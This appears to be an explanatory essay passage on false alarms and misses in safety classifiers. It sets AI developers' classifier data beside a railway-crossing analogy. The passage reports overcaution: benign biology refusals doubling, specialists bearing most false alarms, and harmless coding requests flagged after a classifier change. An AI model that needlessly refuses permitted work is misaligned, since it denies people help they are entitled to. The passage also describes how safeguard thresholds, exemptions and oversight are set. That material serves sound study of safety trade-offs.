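A classifier's false-alarm rate can vary widely even within one subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set. An average over all users would hide that specialists get most of the false alarms. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, which suggests that the errors came from the classifier's limited ability as well as its threshold.

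A classifier may intervene less often because it has become better at telling the classes apart, or because the company has raised the threshold or decided to allow a class it used to block. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. For Fable 5.1, it reported around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that second reduction came from a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. Neither announcement gives a miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of either reduction came without a loss of safety.

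The evidence for Opus 5 is better because it covers both false alarms and missed harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's and caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi points out that the share of tasks that triggered the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

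OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of error for biology requests. The figures describe the model's own responses, without the separate monitors that OpenAI adds:

| Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe response to a severe request | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe response to a dual-use request | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusal of a benign request | 1.1% | 2.2% |

OpenAI describes the last change as a slight regression, although the rate doubled. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how common severe requests are. If one biology request in 1,000 is severe and the rest are benign, the new model gives 55 fewer unsafe responses and about 11,000 more needless refusals per million requests. That is 200 needless refusals for each unsafe response avoided. If only one request in 100,000 is severe, it is 20,000 for each. Some of the test prompts were synthetic or came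 from testers, so the error rates in ordinary use will differ.

### Different thresholds for different users

The same question can come from a vetted laboratory or an unknown account. If misuse is 100 times rarer among vetted laboratories, a request with a 1% chance of being dangerous when it comes from the general public has about a 0.01% chance when it comes from a vetted laboratory. Blocking the laboratory also does more harm, because its work may depend on the answer. Both differences justify a higher threshold for blocking its requests.

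Developers already apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It also offers Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions less restricted access, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

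Thresholds can also become stricter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when an account seems to pose a higher risk.

Sorting users into groups adds new confusions. If the company wrongly classes a researcher as high-risk, the system will refuse requests throughout their field, but it will refuse very few from a dangerous user in the vetted group. The company needs to weight these errors too, possibly more heavily than errors on single requests, because each one affects everything the user asks.

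### What to log

To revise its costs later, the railway needs a record of every event, including those in which the train passed:

- the probabilities of all classes, the chosen label and what the train did
- the versions of the classifier and cost matrix in use, and the class priors they assumed
- who received an alarm, and who confirmed, cancelled or overrode it, with times
- the length of any delay
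- the true class, if somebody established it, and how

The railway can use the probabilities and true classes to apply a proposed cost matrix to past events and count the stops and misses it would have caused. A record of who received what would also reveal gaps like the one in Baltimore County, where 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call.

An event's true class is hardest to establish in the cases where it matters most. Random checks of events labelled clear will rarely find the one where the system missed a person, so train drivers' reports and laser scanner readings are better places to look.

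Detailed logs of AI model use conflict with privacy. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep these logs in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects their data, but Anthropic will probably depend more on customers to learn which requests were blocked by mistake.

Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would stop hiding a safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

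### Who may change the costs

The panel that set the cost matrix should review any change to it, together with the passengers, motorists and residents it consulted. A manager whose bonus depends on punctuality, or an engineer with access to the file, shouldn't be able to lower the penalty for missing a person without that review. Whoever proposes a change should show how it would have altered the system's response to the logged events, and the railway should publish the new matrix with the reason for the change.

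AI developers mostly make these decisions internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for a launch. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its new biology rules before retraining the classifier.

Staff also need the power to make the system more cautious immediately, for example after a near miss. These changes may then stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for reversing them. When an outside report in June described requests that Fable 5 should have blocked, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop them. As a result, harmless coding and debugging requests were flagged more often, and Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier. At the crossing, an emergency change could expire after 60 days unless the panel renews it, so that somebody has to compare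 the misses it prevents with the stops it adds.

### When to reopen the ranking

Based on the crossing's numbers, the railway should reconsider the new rule if persons fall below about 1.1% of events, or if a needless stop turns out to cost more than 37.5. It should also revisit the ranking if a label starts to trigger a different action, such as a report to the police, if trains run faster, or if the camera changes.

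A single missed person calls for an investigation, but it isn't in itself a reason to change the costs. The railway expects about one miss in 10,000 events. If that is the true average, four or more misses in 10,000 events would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so four would be strong evidence that something has changed.

The harm an error does can also change while the requests and the classifier stay the same. Anthropic counts finding software vulnerabilities as high-risk only when other widely available models can't easily find them. Once those models can, a missed request does less harm. Putting a more capable model behind the same classifier means each missed request can do more damage.

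Some wrong values in the cost matrix produce no warning signs. The low damage score behind the Waymo recall may have gone unnoticed for two years before a car hit a pole. The panel should therefore also review the whole matrix once a year, even if nothing has gone wrong.
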